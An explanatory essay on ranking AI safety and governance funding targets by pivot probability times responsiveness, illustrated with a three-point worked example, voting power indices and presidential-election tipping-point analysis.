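# Pivotal and uncertain points: where effort on AI safety and governance changes the outcome most

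## Uncertain, pivotal and movable: three properties of a point

Whether advanced artificial intelligence turns out well depends on many things, such as what the leading laboratories do with their safeguards, which laws legislatures pass, and whether researchers solve certain technical problems. Each of these is a point, meaning any event, decision, actor or technical result on which the overall outcome may depend. People who want to improve the outcome can work on only a few points, and three properties matter in choosing them. A point is uncertain if its own result is hard to predict, pivotal if its result changes the overall outcome, and movable if money or work can shift its result. Uncertainty is usually the easiest of the three to see, but it is a poor indicator of whether a point is pivotal or movable.

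The choice now involves a lot of money. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all donations to the field in 2017 at around $9 million. In 2025 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. (80,000 Hours gives career advice, and Coefficient is its main funder.) Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, with some double counting.

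Effort on AI safety and governance could go to many places. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Michael Dickens to survey the field and ask where the next dollar or worker would reduce risk most. His review covers 34 areas and 77 organisations, but he had three months and looked closely at only two subjects, advocacy about AI extinction risk and the effects of AI on animals. Grantmakers are also short of time. According to 80,000 Hours, they mostly rely on personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the track record of similar grants, while explicit calculation helps with smaller questions, such as the chance that a bill passes Congress.

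That chance measures how uncertain the bill is. It is no evidence that passing the bill would change anything else, but it may help show where a donor's money could affect the outcome. A donor can't change the result for a law that will pass anyway or one that is sure to fail, and the same money may well move a close contest further than a lopsided one. Dickens, arguing that AI regulation is politically feasible, points to SB 1047, a California bill that got through the legislature and fell only to a veto, and infers from the near-win that a win is not far off.

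More precisely, a yes-or-no point is most uncertain when its probability is 50%. It is pivotal when, given how everything else turns out, the overall outcome is good if the point goes well and bad if it goes badly. Nobody knows the rest in advance, so we can only give a pivot probability, which is the chance that the other points turn out so that this one decides the overall outcome. Responsiveness is how much one more unit of money or work raises the probability of the point's good result, for instance in percentage points per million dollars.

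In AI safety writing, a "pivotal act" is a single action that decisively removes the danger. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to stretching the term to cover acts that only delay the technology by some years. A pivotal point is different and can be much smaller, such as a single committee vote.

### A worked example

Suppose a good outcome requires two things. The leading AI developer must keep its safeguards (A), and there must be at least one working law, either a new federal law that passes (B) or an existing state law that survives (C). Let the probabilities, which are invented, be 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.95 for C. Assume for now that the three are independent, so learning how one turned out would not change the odds on the others.

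Both laws are missing with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so at least one is in place with probability 0.975. The developer also has to keep its safeguards, which makes the probability of a good outcome 0.9 × 0.975 = 0.8775.

The federal law (B) is a coin flip, so a funder who always chooses the most uncertain point will spend everything on it, even though it is unlikely to decide the outcome. If the developer drops its safeguards, the outcome is bad with or without the federal law. If the state law survives, the federal law adds nothing, because one working law is enough. B therefore decides the outcome only when the developer keeps its safeguards and the state law falls. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

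A decides the outcome whenever at least one law is in place, so its pivot probability is 0.975. C decides the outcome when the developer holds firm and the federal law fails, so its pivot probability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

B's pivot probability does not depend on B's own probability. The federal law could become nearly certain or nearly hopeless and its pivot probability would stay at 0.045. This is well known in reliability engineering, which studies how the parts of a machine contribute to its working. Rausand explains in *Component Importance* that the chance that a component is critical depends on the structure of the system and the reliability of the other components, not on its own reliability. B's probability does affect C's pivot probability, because the state law matters more when the federal law is more likely to fail. If the federal law's chances rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the state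 law's pivot probability would drop from 0.45 to 0.09, so uncertainty about the federal law is, in this example, a reason to defend the state law.

To account for responsiveness, suppose $1 million raises the probability of A by 0.1 percentage points, of B by 2 points and of C by 0.5 points. These figures are generous to the federal law, because they assume the same money raises its probability twenty times as much as the developer's.

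| Point | Probability of good result | Pivot probability | Shift per $1 million | Gain in overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: developer keeps its safeguards | 0.90 | 0.975 | 0.1 points | about 0.10 points |
| B: new federal law passes | 0.50 | 0.045 | 2 points | 0.09 points |
| C: state law survives | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.5 points | about 0.23 points |

Each gain is the pivot probability times the shift. Calculating the outcome for C directly gives the same result. With the state law at 0.955 instead of 0.95, the probability of a good outcome is 0.87975, which is 0.225 percentage points higher than before.

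So the state law is the best use of the funder's money, by a factor of more than two, even though it is the least uncertain of the three points and neither the most pivotal nor the most responsive. A funder who picks the most uncertain point ends up with B, the worst of the three. Picking the most pivotal point, A, is hardly any better, because A is so hard to move.

The invented numbers would have to be much further off for B to catch up with C than for A to do so. B would catch up only if money moved the federal law by 5 points per million, ten times as far as it moves the state law. A would catch up if money moved the developer by about 0.23 points per million, so anyone who could influence the developer at a half or a third of the assumed cost would get more for their money there than on the state law.

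### The product rule

The calculation generalises to a single line:

gain = value at stake × pivot probability × responsiveness

The value at stake is how much better the good overall outcome is than the bad one. An extra unit of effort raises the chance that the point goes well. This matters only when the point decides the overall outcome, in which case a good result at the point is worth the whole value at stake. (In calculus terms, pivot probability is the slope of the probability of a good overall outcome against the probability that the point goes well.) The effort's leverage is the gain per unit of effort.

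A gain of this kind is an expected value, which is the sum of the good and bad results an action might have, each multiplied by its probability. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* gives the example of a rescue effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people, which has an expected value of 10 lives. A 20% chance of saving 50 people has the same expected value. In the three-point example, $1 million spent on the state law buys 0.00225 of the value at stake, so it is worth spending if the good outcome is worth at least $444 million more than the bad one. For the federal law, the threshold is about $1.1 billion. All three points affect the same outcome, so the value at stake doesn't affect their ranking. It matters when a funder compares them with points that affect a different outcome, such as a pandemic.

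The rule is about marginal effort, which is the next unit of money or work on top of what people already spend. *EA Concept*, an introductory page on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), uses the standard example of water and diamonds. People would die without water, but where it is plentiful, one more gallon is worth very little, while one more diamond fetches a high price. In the example above, A is like the water. Making the developer's safeguards certain would add 9.75 points to the probability of a good outcome, and making the state law certain would add only 2.25, but the next million does more good if it is spent on the state law.

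The ranking in the table is for the next million dollars and will not hold forever. At a constant 0.5 percentage points per million, $10 million would raise the state law's probability from 0.95 to 1, and more money could not improve it. The federal law's pivot probability would then be zero, because the state law would always be in place, so every later dollar should go to the developer. In practice, returns would diminish well before that point. A funder with $100 million therefore has to redo the ranking as it spends the money.

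The three factors multiply, so one near zero makes the product small even when the others are large. Budolfson and Spears, in a chapter on the marginal effect of donations, call this the "hidden zero problem". They treat the good done by a donated dollar as the product of the good from more of a charity's activity, the extra activity from a bigger budget, and the growth in the budget from the donation. They most suspect the last of being zero. For example, if another donor would have filled the gap anyway, the budget ends up the same size and the donation achieves nothing through that charity, even if the charity is top-ranked. In the terms used above, the last two factors are both part of responsiveness.

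Technical and policy research also reduces risk only when governments and AI companies adopt the recommendations, according to the summary of Dickens's review. A good result that nobody adopts doesn't reduce risk at all. Scoring sheets that add up marks for each quality of a project are therefore misleading. The federal law would get full marks for openness and responsiveness, and would lose only a few for its pivot probability of 0.045.

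A funder does not have to put a figure on everything. 80,000 Hours recommends good proxies over explicit expected-value calculations for most decisions, because model errors and omitted factors can make the estimates wildly wrong, often too optimistic. The warning applies here, since real pivot probabilities will be guesses. But a proxy can omit important factors too. "Work where the outcome is most open" omits pivot probability, which differs more than twentyfold between A and B in the example.

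### Which direction is good

In slides on AI safety strategy, Cotton Barratt (2017) already advised looking for variables that people can significantly affect and that significantly affect the probability of a good outcome. These two conditions are the same as responsiveness and pivotality. Cotton Barratt treated uncertainty separately, under variables that nobody is trying to change but that still affect which work to prefer, such as whether advanced AI is five years away or fifty.

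The slides also require that people know which direction is good. They list the amount of well-directed safety work as a good target and the arrival date of advanced AI as a bad one. The A, B, C example assumes that a federal law could only help and that the federal and state laws are independent. The bills before Congress in 2026 put both assumptions in doubt.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft from Senate negotiators would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. It is still uncertain whether any such law will pass. In *What the Blue Wave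 Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect Democrats to hold both chambers from January 2027 and think the midterm results could bring a federal standard.

If the federal law is strong enough to do the job alone, overriding the state law doesn't change the arithmetic, because one working law is enough. C's 0.95 becomes the chance that the state law survives when no federal law passes. If the federal law instead removes the state law and is too weak to replace it, a good outcome requires that the developer keep its safeguards, the federal law fail and the state law survive. The probability of a good outcome then falls to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.4275. The federal law is as uncertain as before, but its pivot probability rises from 0.045 to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the million dollars that raised its chance of passing by 2 points now lowers the chance of a good outcome by 1.7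 points.

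## Pivot probability: the chance that one part decides the whole

In both versions of the example, the federal law's pivot probability did not depend on its own chance of passing. The same is true of every yes-or-no point that is independent of the others. The proof is short and also shows when the result fails.

### The derivation

Let p be the probability that one point goes well, and P the probability that the overall outcome is good. Write f for the outcome itself, with f = 1 if it is good and f = 0 if it is bad, so that P is the expected value of f, or E[f]. The point either succeeds or fails, so P is a weighted average of two cases:

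P = p × E[f given success] + (1 − p) × E[f given failure]

If the state law (C) survives, the outcome is good whenever the developer keeps its safeguards, which has probability 0.9. If it falls, a good outcome needs both the developer's safeguards and the federal law, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The state law has a 0.95 chance of surviving, so the overall probability of a good outcome is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.8775, the same as before.

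Neither the 0.9 nor the 0.45 depends on the state law's own 0.95, because the points are independent. So P rises in a straight line as p rises, and the slope of the line is the difference between the two cases:

dP/dp = E[f given success] − E[f given failure]

For the state law, this difference is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, which equals its pivot probability. The two are always equal. If the other points turn out so that the overall outcome is good regardless of this one, that case adds the same probability to both terms and cancels. If they make the outcome bad regardless, the case adds nothing to either term. Only the cases in which this point decides the outcome remain, so the difference is their total probability and does not depend on p.

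Because the line is straight, the slope holds even for large changes, as long as only one point changes. Making the federal law certain would add 0.5 × 0.045 = 0.0225 to the probability of a good outcome, as much as making the state law certain. Making both certain would still add 0.0225 in total, because one working law is enough.

The argument also assumes that success at a point never makes the outcome worse. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, build this condition into their definition of a voting rule, under which an extra yes vote can't turn a passed bill into a blocked one. Laws that override other laws can violate the condition. The slope is then the chance that success at the point saves the outcome minus the chance that it ruins the outcome. A federal law with a 30% chance of saving the outcome and a 30% chance of ruining it would decide the outcome 60% of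 the time, but funding its passage would gain nothing on average, so a funder would do better to work on what the law contains.

### Variance mixes pivotality with uncertainty

People who build forecasting models often rank the inputs by how much each contributes to the variance of the result, which is the result's average squared distance from its mean. An outcome that is 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise has variance P(1 − P), which is about 0.107 in the example.

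To find the part of this due to one point alone, imagine learning how that point turned out and nothing else. With probability p the forecast moves to E[f given success], and with probability 1 − p it moves to E[f given failure]. The gap between these two forecasts is the pivot probability, and a quantity that takes two values a distance d apart, with probabilities p and 1 − p, has variance p(1 − p)d². So:

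variance due to the point alone = p(1 − p) × (pivot probability)²

| Point | p(1 − p) | Pivot probability | Variance due to the point alone | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: developer keeps its safeguards | 0.09 | 0.975 | 0.086 | 80% |
| B: new federal law passes | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.0005 | 0.5% |
| C: state law survives | 0.0475 | 0.45 | 0.0096 | 9% |

The remaining 11% comes from the points in combination and belongs to no single one.

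The factor p(1 − p) measures uncertainty and is zero when the result is certain. With these numbers, the variance ranking happens to match the ranking by pivot probability, and it avoids the mistake of putting the federal law first. But if the developer becomes more dependable and A rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the developer's variance drops to 0.0094 and the state law's rises to 0.0116, so a sensitivity chart would rank the state law first. The developer's pivot probability is still 0.975, almost twice the state law's 0.495. A safeguard that almost never fails can look unimportant on such a chart, even if the whole outcome depends on it, because it contributes little variance.

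Variance, p(1 − p), is the right measure for someone who wants a sharper forecast, but it matters for changing the outcome only so far as it affects responsiveness.

### Components and committee members

Engineers call the slope dP/dp Birnbaum importance. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand credits Birnbaum with proposing it in 1969 and defines it as the partial derivative of the system's reliability with respect to one component's reliability, holding the others constant.

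Sometimes engineers know a system's design but not how reliable its parts are. Lecture notes for the University of Oslo's *STK3405* describe Birnbaum's measure for this situation. It takes every combination of working and failed states the other components can be in, and calculates the fraction in which a given component is critical. In the three-point example, for each point, the other two can turn out in four ways. The developer is critical in three of the four and each law in one, so the developer scores 3/4 and each law scores 1/4.

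The same count measures power on a committee. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure of a member's power is the probability that their vote decides a motion if all the other members vote by tossing a fair coin. Lionel Penrose published the idea in 1946, and John Banzhaf came to it independently in 1965. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) describes how others reinvented it several more times while Penrose's work was forgotten.

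In a committee whose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, a motion needs 51 to pass. The two smaller members have only 50 votes together, so a motion needs the support of the 50-vote member and at least one of the others. The AI example has the same structure, with the developer as the 50-vote member and the two laws as the others. The measures are again 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so the member with 49 votes is no more likely to decide the outcome than the member with one.

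From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in the European Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members' yes votes came to exactly 11, which was impossible because their weights were all even. Felsenthal and Machover put the measure at 5/16 for each of the three large countries, 3/16 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg.

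Under coin-flip voting, Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side half the time. A voter wins whenever its vote decides the outcome and half the time otherwise, so its chance of winning is one half plus half its pivot probability. For France that is 21/32, only modestly higher than Luxembourg's 16/32. Being on the winning side often is therefore weak evidence of influence. A lobby group that backs only bills with large majorities can have a perfect record without having decided any of the votes.

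Another well-known index counts orderings instead of combinations. Shapley and Shubik proposed it in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) as a way to find biases that the designers of a voting system never intended. Members declare their support one after another in random order, and the member whose votes bring the total to the quota gets the credit. *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988) quotes an explanation in which the order represents how strongly members support the bill, with the most enthusiastic first.

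The members of the 50-49-1 committee can line up in six orders. The 50-vote member is the one who brings the total to at least 51 when it comes second or third, which happens in four orders. Each of the other two members does this only when it comes second, right after the 50-vote member, which happens in one order. The Shapley–Shubik values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

These values add up to 1, while the Penrose–Banzhaf figures add up to 1.25. Felsenthal and Machover explain the difference by two ideas of power: influence over whether a motion passes, and the expected share of a prize that the winners divide. On a committee of three equal members, each member's Shapley–Shubik value is 1/3 whether a motion needs a majority or unanimity. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity. For anyone trying to change what the committee decides, one member's vote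 matters twice as much under majority rule, and the Shapley–Shubik values don't reflect this difference. The sociologist James Coleman made a related objection in 1971, that committees usually decide whether to take an action, and the winners can't divide its consequences as they like. That holds for AI safeguards too, so influence is the relevant idea for choosing where to work. Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit among funders.

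The pivot probabilities of A, B and C add up to 1.47, so they are not shares of a whole, and splitting a budget in proportion to them would make no sense. The pivot probability of a bloc also can't be found by adding up those of its members. In 1958, the pivot probabilities of France, Germany and Belgium added up to 0.8125, but a bloc of the three that always voted together would have had a pivot probability of 0.75.

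Coleman also proposed analyzing the cases in which a bill passes separately from those in which it fails. If we do the same with good and bad outcomes in the AI example, the result depends on a point's own probability again. Given a bad outcome, the chance that the federal law would have prevented it is about 18%. This is the probability that the developer held firm and both laws were missing, 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0225, divided by the 0.1225 probability of a bad outcome. It is four times the federal law's pivot probability of 4.5%, partly because the federal law fails so often and partly because something was missing in every bad outcome. A post-mortem will therefore make an uncertain point look more important than it was when there was still time to act.

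### The coin-flip objection

These measures have been used in law, so it matters whether the coin-flip assumption is sound. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, a 1967 New York case, the court relied on Banzhaf in deciding how to measure a legislator's voting power. A 1972 Nassau County law, described in *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors*, measured a county supervisor's power by the mathematical possibility of casting a decisive vote.

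Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, argue that real electorates do not behave as if each person voted by tossing a coin. If a million people did vote that way, the result would land between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95% of the time. The typical margin, as a share of the vote, would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, and a voter's chance of being decisive would therefore fall only with the square root too. Banzhaf used this reasoning in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968) to conclude that the Electoral College, in which states choose the US president by weighted votes, favours people in large states.

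Gelman and colleagues checked the assumption against the presidential vote in each state from 1960 to 2000. If margins shrink with the square root of the number of voters, they are proportional to that number raised to the power −0.5. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16, so votes in large states were hardly closer than votes in small ones. The exponents for elections to state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and for European national elections, were also closer to zero than to −0.5.

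To find the cause, they ran a simulation that removed the national swing from each presidential election, shuffled the congressional districts at random and assembled imaginary states from them. The exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-flip model predicts. So the model fails because voters move together, in national, regional and state-wide swings. If margins do not depend on state size, a voter's chance of being decisive within a state is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters. Giving each state votes in proportion to its population is then basically fair, whereas under the coin-flip model votes would have to be proportional to the square root of population.

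Felsenthal and Machover had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. They say the measure describes what the voting rule itself gives each member, not how anyone will vote. They compare it to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful. The four largest EU members had ten votes each under the 1995 rule, and nobody thought this gave them equal diplomatic weight. Felsenthal and Machover also argue that treating every combination of votes as equally likely is the best available assumption, because people who write a constitution can't know which alliances and issues will matter decades later. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* gives some experimental support. It put subjects with blocks of votes into online chat rooms, where vote-trading was the main political force left, and found that two standard indices did reflect the subjects' power.

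Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing political patterns, but they want the assumptions behind it to fit the real world on average. They point out that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, for example by having voters swing together. Their argument seems right, at least for large electorates, where such swings appear in every system they examined. For a small council with unknown future issues, Felsenthal and Machover's defence is more convincing.

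A funder choosing what to support this year has no reason to pretend to such ignorance. The table shows how much the forecast matters.

| Committee member | Counterpart in the AI example | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Pivot probability from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 votes | A: developer | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.975 |
| 49 votes | B: federal law | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.045 |
| 1 vote | C: state law | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.45 |

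The two laws are equally important under the rules alone, but the forecast makes the state law ten times as likely to decide the outcome, because the federal law will probably be missing. A member who can never be decisive under the rules, like Luxembourg, has a pivot probability of zero whatever the forecast, so checking the rules before paying for a poll is worthwhile.

Mihaley (2025), in *Measuring the Strategic Value of States in the U.S. Electoral College*, objects that the indices ignore how competitive each state is. In her four-state example, California has 54 votes, Pennsylvania and Illinois have 19 each, and Georgia has 16, and a candidate needs 55 of the 108 to win. California is decisive in seven of the eight ways the other three can vote, and each of the other states is decisive in one of eight. By the derivation above, California's own competitiveness doesn't change its 7/8;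 whether a campaign can flip the state is a question of responsiveness. But California's competitiveness does affect the other states' chances. If California were certain to back a candidate, Georgia's chance of deciding whether that candidate wins would double from 1/8 to 1/4, and it would fall to zero if California were certain to oppose the candidate.

### When points move together

The derivation assumed independent points, but political swings affect many points at once. Congress and a state legislature may well become friendlier in the same year. One point's success is then also evidence about the others, so E[f given success] − E[f given failure] no longer measures only that point's own effect.

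Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes a voter's power as this kind of difference: the chance of a yes result if the voter votes yes, minus the chance if the voter votes no. If Luxembourg had always copied France's vote while the others tossed coins, the chance of a positive decision would have differed by 5/16 between the days Luxembourg voted yes and the days it voted no. France's vote would have caused the whole difference, since changing Luxembourg's vote alone could never change the result. Using the formula correctly means changing one vote while holding the others fixed.

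As Felsenthal and Machover recount, the mathematician Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the Shapley–Shubik index also measures influence if the voters behave in effect like clones. Each tosses a separate coin, but all the coins have the same probability q of landing on yes, and q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On the 50-49-1 committee, the largest member is decisive unless both others vote no, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)². Averaged over all values of q, this is 2/3. Each of the others is decisive with probability q(1 − q), which averages 1/6. Correlation between votes can therefore account for the change from 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, without assuming that the voters are dividing a prize.

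In the AI example, suppose the political climate is equally likely to be favourable or hostile to AI regulation. In a favourable climate, the federal law passes with probability 0.9 and the state law is certain to survive. In a hostile climate, the federal law passes with probability 0.1 and the state law survives with probability 0.9. The averages are still 0.5 for the federal law and 0.95 for the state law, and the developer keeps its safeguards with probability 0.9 in either climate. But the probability that both laws are missing rises from 0.025 to 0.045, because they tend to fail together, and the probability of a good outcome falls from 0.8775 to 0.8595.

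The forecast rises to 0.9 if the federal law passes and drops to 0.819 if it fails, a gap of 0.081. The federal law's pivot probability is still 0.045, because the state law's overall chance of falling has not changed. The other 0.036 of the gap arises because the federal law's passage or failure is also evidence about the climate. An analyst who estimated the federal law's importance by comparing outcomes in past cases with and without such laws would overstate it by 80%.

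A funder also has to consider in which climate the money makes a difference. The points are independent within each climate, so the derivation still holds there, and the funder has to calculate the gain in each climate and then average the results. The state law is at risk only in the hostile climate, where the federal law fails nine times out of ten and the state law's pivot probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The million dollars that raises the state law's overall chance of survival by 0.5 percentage points therefore adds about 0.41 percentage points to the probability of a good outcome, compared with 0.23 when the laws were independent.

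The federal law's pivot probability is zero in the favourable climate, where the state law is safe, and 0.09 in the hostile one. If the million dollars raises the federal law's chance of passing by 2 points in both climates, the gain is still 0.09 points. If that 2-point average increase comes entirely from the hostile climate, the gain doubles to 0.18 points. If the money helps only in the favourable climate, when Congress is already sympathetic, the gain is zero, even though the federal law is more likely to pass.

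## Why the closest contest in an election need not be the pivotal one

US presidential elections illustrate this kind of correlation well because the rules are public, pollsters survey many of the states repeatedly, and forecasts can be compared with results every four years. Each state is a point. The states and Washington, D.C. have 538 electoral votes in total, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The candidate with the most popular votes in each place takes all its electoral votes, except in Maine and Nebraska.

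### The tipping-point state

Analysts often identify the state that gave the winner of a US presidential election a majority by ordering the states from the winner's best margin to the worst and adding up their electoral votes. The tipping-point state is the one that brings the total to at least 270. In the University of Virginia Center for Politics' count for 2020, Joe Biden's total starts with Washington, D.C. and Vermont, which have three votes each. Pennsylvania later brings it to 269, and Wisconsin, the tipping-point state, brings it to 279. Biden's margins in Arizona and Georgia were smaller, but he had enough electoral votes without them.

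The closest state and the tipping-point state can have very different margins. In 1984 Ronald Reagan won every state except Minnesota, where Walter Mondale got 49.7% of the vote to Reagan's 49.6%. The closest state that Reagan won was Massachusetts, by 51.2% to 48.4%, which raised his total from 512 electoral votes to 525, according to Akashic's *Presidential Election · 1984*. Neither state affected who won the election. The tipping-point state was Michigan, which Reagan won by 18.99 points, according to a table by David Baron. To win, Mondale would have needed almost one voter in ten nationwide to switch sides.

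The gap was much smaller in 2024. *The 2024 presidential election was close, not a landslide* (Rakich and Brown, 2024) reports that Donald Trump won Wisconsin by 0.9 points, Michigan by 1.4 and Pennsylvania by 1.7. Wisconsin was the closest state, but Pennsylvania was the tipping point, because it took Trump from 268 electoral votes to 287. Kamala Harris needed all three states to reach exactly 270, so winning Wisconsin alone would not have won her the election. She lost Wisconsin by 29,397 votes and the three states together by about 230,000, according to the vote counts in Akashic's *Razor-Thin Margins*.

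But winning Pennsylvania alone would not have won Harris the election either. Trump had 312 electoral votes, 42 more than he needed, and the largest state he won, Texas, has 40. With the other results unchanged, no single state was pivotal in 2024. Pennsylvania was the tipping point in a different sense. If every state had shifted towards Harris by the same amount, a shift just large enough to flip Pennsylvania would have won her the election.

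A single state rarely decides a US presidential election on its own. 538's *The 2024 election could come down to a single tipping-point state* (2024) counts seven such elections among the 39 from 1868 to 2020, the last two in 2000 and 2004. In 538's September 2024 forecast, Pennsylvania was the tipping point in 18% of simulations. The tipping-point state decided the election on its own in only about one simulation in eight. Pennsylvania was that state in about 17% of those cases, or roughly 2% of all simulations.

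Pennsylvania's pivot probability was higher than 2%, because a state can be necessary without being the tipping point. A candidate who wins with 275 electoral votes would have lost if any one of their larger states, including the safe ones, had gone the other way. Although the tipping-point state is a useful label after an election, a campaign deciding where to spend money needs the pivot probability.

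### States that are close only in a landslide

Minnesota was close in 1984 because Reagan won nationally by 18 points and the state was about 18 points more Democratic than the country. If the national vote had been tied, Mondale would probably have won Minnesota easily.

The forecaster Nate Silver made the same point in The New Republic in 2008, arguing that Minnesota mattered less than it seemed to. John McCain would not win Minnesota without also winning Wisconsin, or Wisconsin without also winning Michigan, and winning Wisconsin and Michigan would already have made him president.

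Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events that Have Never Occurred*, measured how much states' results move together. They fitted a forecasting model to the elections from 1948 to 1988 and split its errors into national, regional and state-specific parts. These were typically about 2.5 percentage points for the country, 2.5 for a region outside the South and 3.5 for a single state. About half the variance in a state's result, relative to the forecast, therefore comes from swings it shares with other states.

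They used this model to estimate the chance that one vote would decide each election. It was around 1 in 10 million in most years, but in the landslides of 1964, 1972 and 1984 it was on the order of 1 in hundreds of millions in every state, including Minnesota in 1984. They trust the exact figures for landslides less because those depend on how the model treats extreme results.

Shared swings also explain why an election can be a toss-up without being likely to be close. Neyman (2024), in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, put the chance that one extra Pennsylvania vote would decide the election at 1 in 3 million, then raised it to about 1 in 1 million a week before the election. A commenter on the post who had made a similar estimate admitted to assuming that the election would be close because it was a toss-up, and so privately overrating Pennsylvania's chance of being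 decisive. One late-October forecast by *The Economist* gave Trump a 20% chance of winning all seven swing states and Harris a 7% chance. If the seven states had been independent coin flips, the chance of a sweep by either candidate would have been under 2%.

### One vote in ten million

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, did the calculation for 2008 with a simple formula:

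chance that one vote decides the election = chance that the state is needed × chance that its vote is tied if it is needed

The chance that the state is needed is its pivot probability. The chance of a tie if it is needed is its responsiveness, since one more vote changes the state's result only if the other votes are tied. This second chance is conditional because swings are shared across states, so we need to know how close the state will be when the rest of the country is evenly divided, rather than how close it is on average.

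They started from Silver's forecast of 24 October 2008, which was based on state polls, and simulated the election 10,000 times, with a national swing and separate errors for each state. For a state with 5 electoral votes, for example, they counted the simulations in which the candidates were fewer than 5 electoral votes apart in the rest of the country. They added half of those in which the gap was exactly 5, because the state could then produce a tie in the Electoral College.

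An exact tie in a state's popular vote is too rare to show up in 10,000 simulations, so the researchers estimated its probability from a bell curve. They fitted the curve to the mean and spread of the state's popular-vote margin, using only the simulations in which the state was needed to win the election.

| State | Chance that it is needed | Chance of a tie if it is needed | Chance that one vote decides |
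|---|---|---|---|
| California | 18% | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 560 million |
| New Hampshire | under 1% | 1 in 70,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| New Mexico | 1.2% | about 1 in 77,000 | about 1 in 6 million |

The New Mexico row follows from their estimate that 1,000 extra voters would have a 1.3% chance of flipping the state if it were needed. California was fifteen times as likely as New Mexico to be needed, but a vote there was almost ninety times less likely to decide the election. California was pivotal but almost impossible to move, like the developer in the three-point example.

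A single vote was most likely to decide the election in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where the chance was roughly 1 in 10 million. The national average was 1 in 60 million. A campaign could therefore do as much by turning out 1,000 extra supporters in New Mexico as by turning out 10,000 chosen at random nationwide. Either would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of swinging the election.

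The state forecasts behind these figures were within 3 percentage points of the result in 39 of the 50 states, but nobody can check the probability of a tie in the same way.

### Where the campaigns go

Presidential campaigns seem to follow much the same logic. Strömberg (2008), in *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*, modeled how candidates should divide their resources among the states to maximize their chance of winning. The model accounts for each state's electoral votes, its forecast result and the uncertainty of that forecast. The correlation between the model's optimal visits and candidates' actual visits was 0.9 in both 2000 and 2004.

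Strömberg (2024) updates the model in *The Electoral College*. Campaigns should go where a state is most likely to have both a close vote and decisive electoral votes, and in 2024 that was Pennsylvania. The campaigns seem to have agreed, since by mid-September they and their allies had booked nearly $137 million of advertising there, according to 538, more than a quarter of the total for the seven main swing states. Michigan came second with about $97 million, and Wisconsin, which turned out to be the closest state, got less.

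The states that matter can change completely. California and New York received the most candidate visits in 1976, 12% and 10% of the total, but candidates ignored both in 2020. Visits also became much more concentrated, with inequality between states more than doubling by Strömberg's measure. Strömberg attributes this mainly to political polarization, which left fewer states near 50–50, and partly to better polling, which lets campaigns identify safe states early. Less uncertainty about a state's result made it easier to see where effort would be wasted.

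In Strömberg's model, a national popular vote would spread campaign attention more evenly. But it would not necessarily give the average voter more influence. Gelman and Katz estimated that the average probability of a decisive vote from 1960 to 2000 was about the same under the Electoral College, a popular vote and winner-take-all congressional districts.

Strömberg's correlation is good evidence about what campaigns believe, but it doesn't show that visits win votes. The 2024 guide cites estimates that the 2012 campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the states they targeted most heavily, but higher turnout on both sides need not change who wins.

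### Is the chance of a decisive vote practically zero?

Some scholars think that 1 in 10 million is far too high. The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *On the Probability of Being Decisive*, defends the use of a formula that Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky published in 1993. It treats voters as weighted coins, each with the same known probability p of landing on the leading candidate. For n voters, the chance of an exact tie is then approximately

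[4p(1 − p)]^(n/2) ÷ √(πn/2)

If 120 million people vote and p is exactly 0.5, as the coin-flip assumption behind Banzhaf's index has it, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 13,700. If p is 0.505, so that one candidate is expected to win by a single percentage point, the chance drops to about 1 in 10^2,610. With a chance that small, voting would be pointless as a way to affect the result, whatever was at stake.

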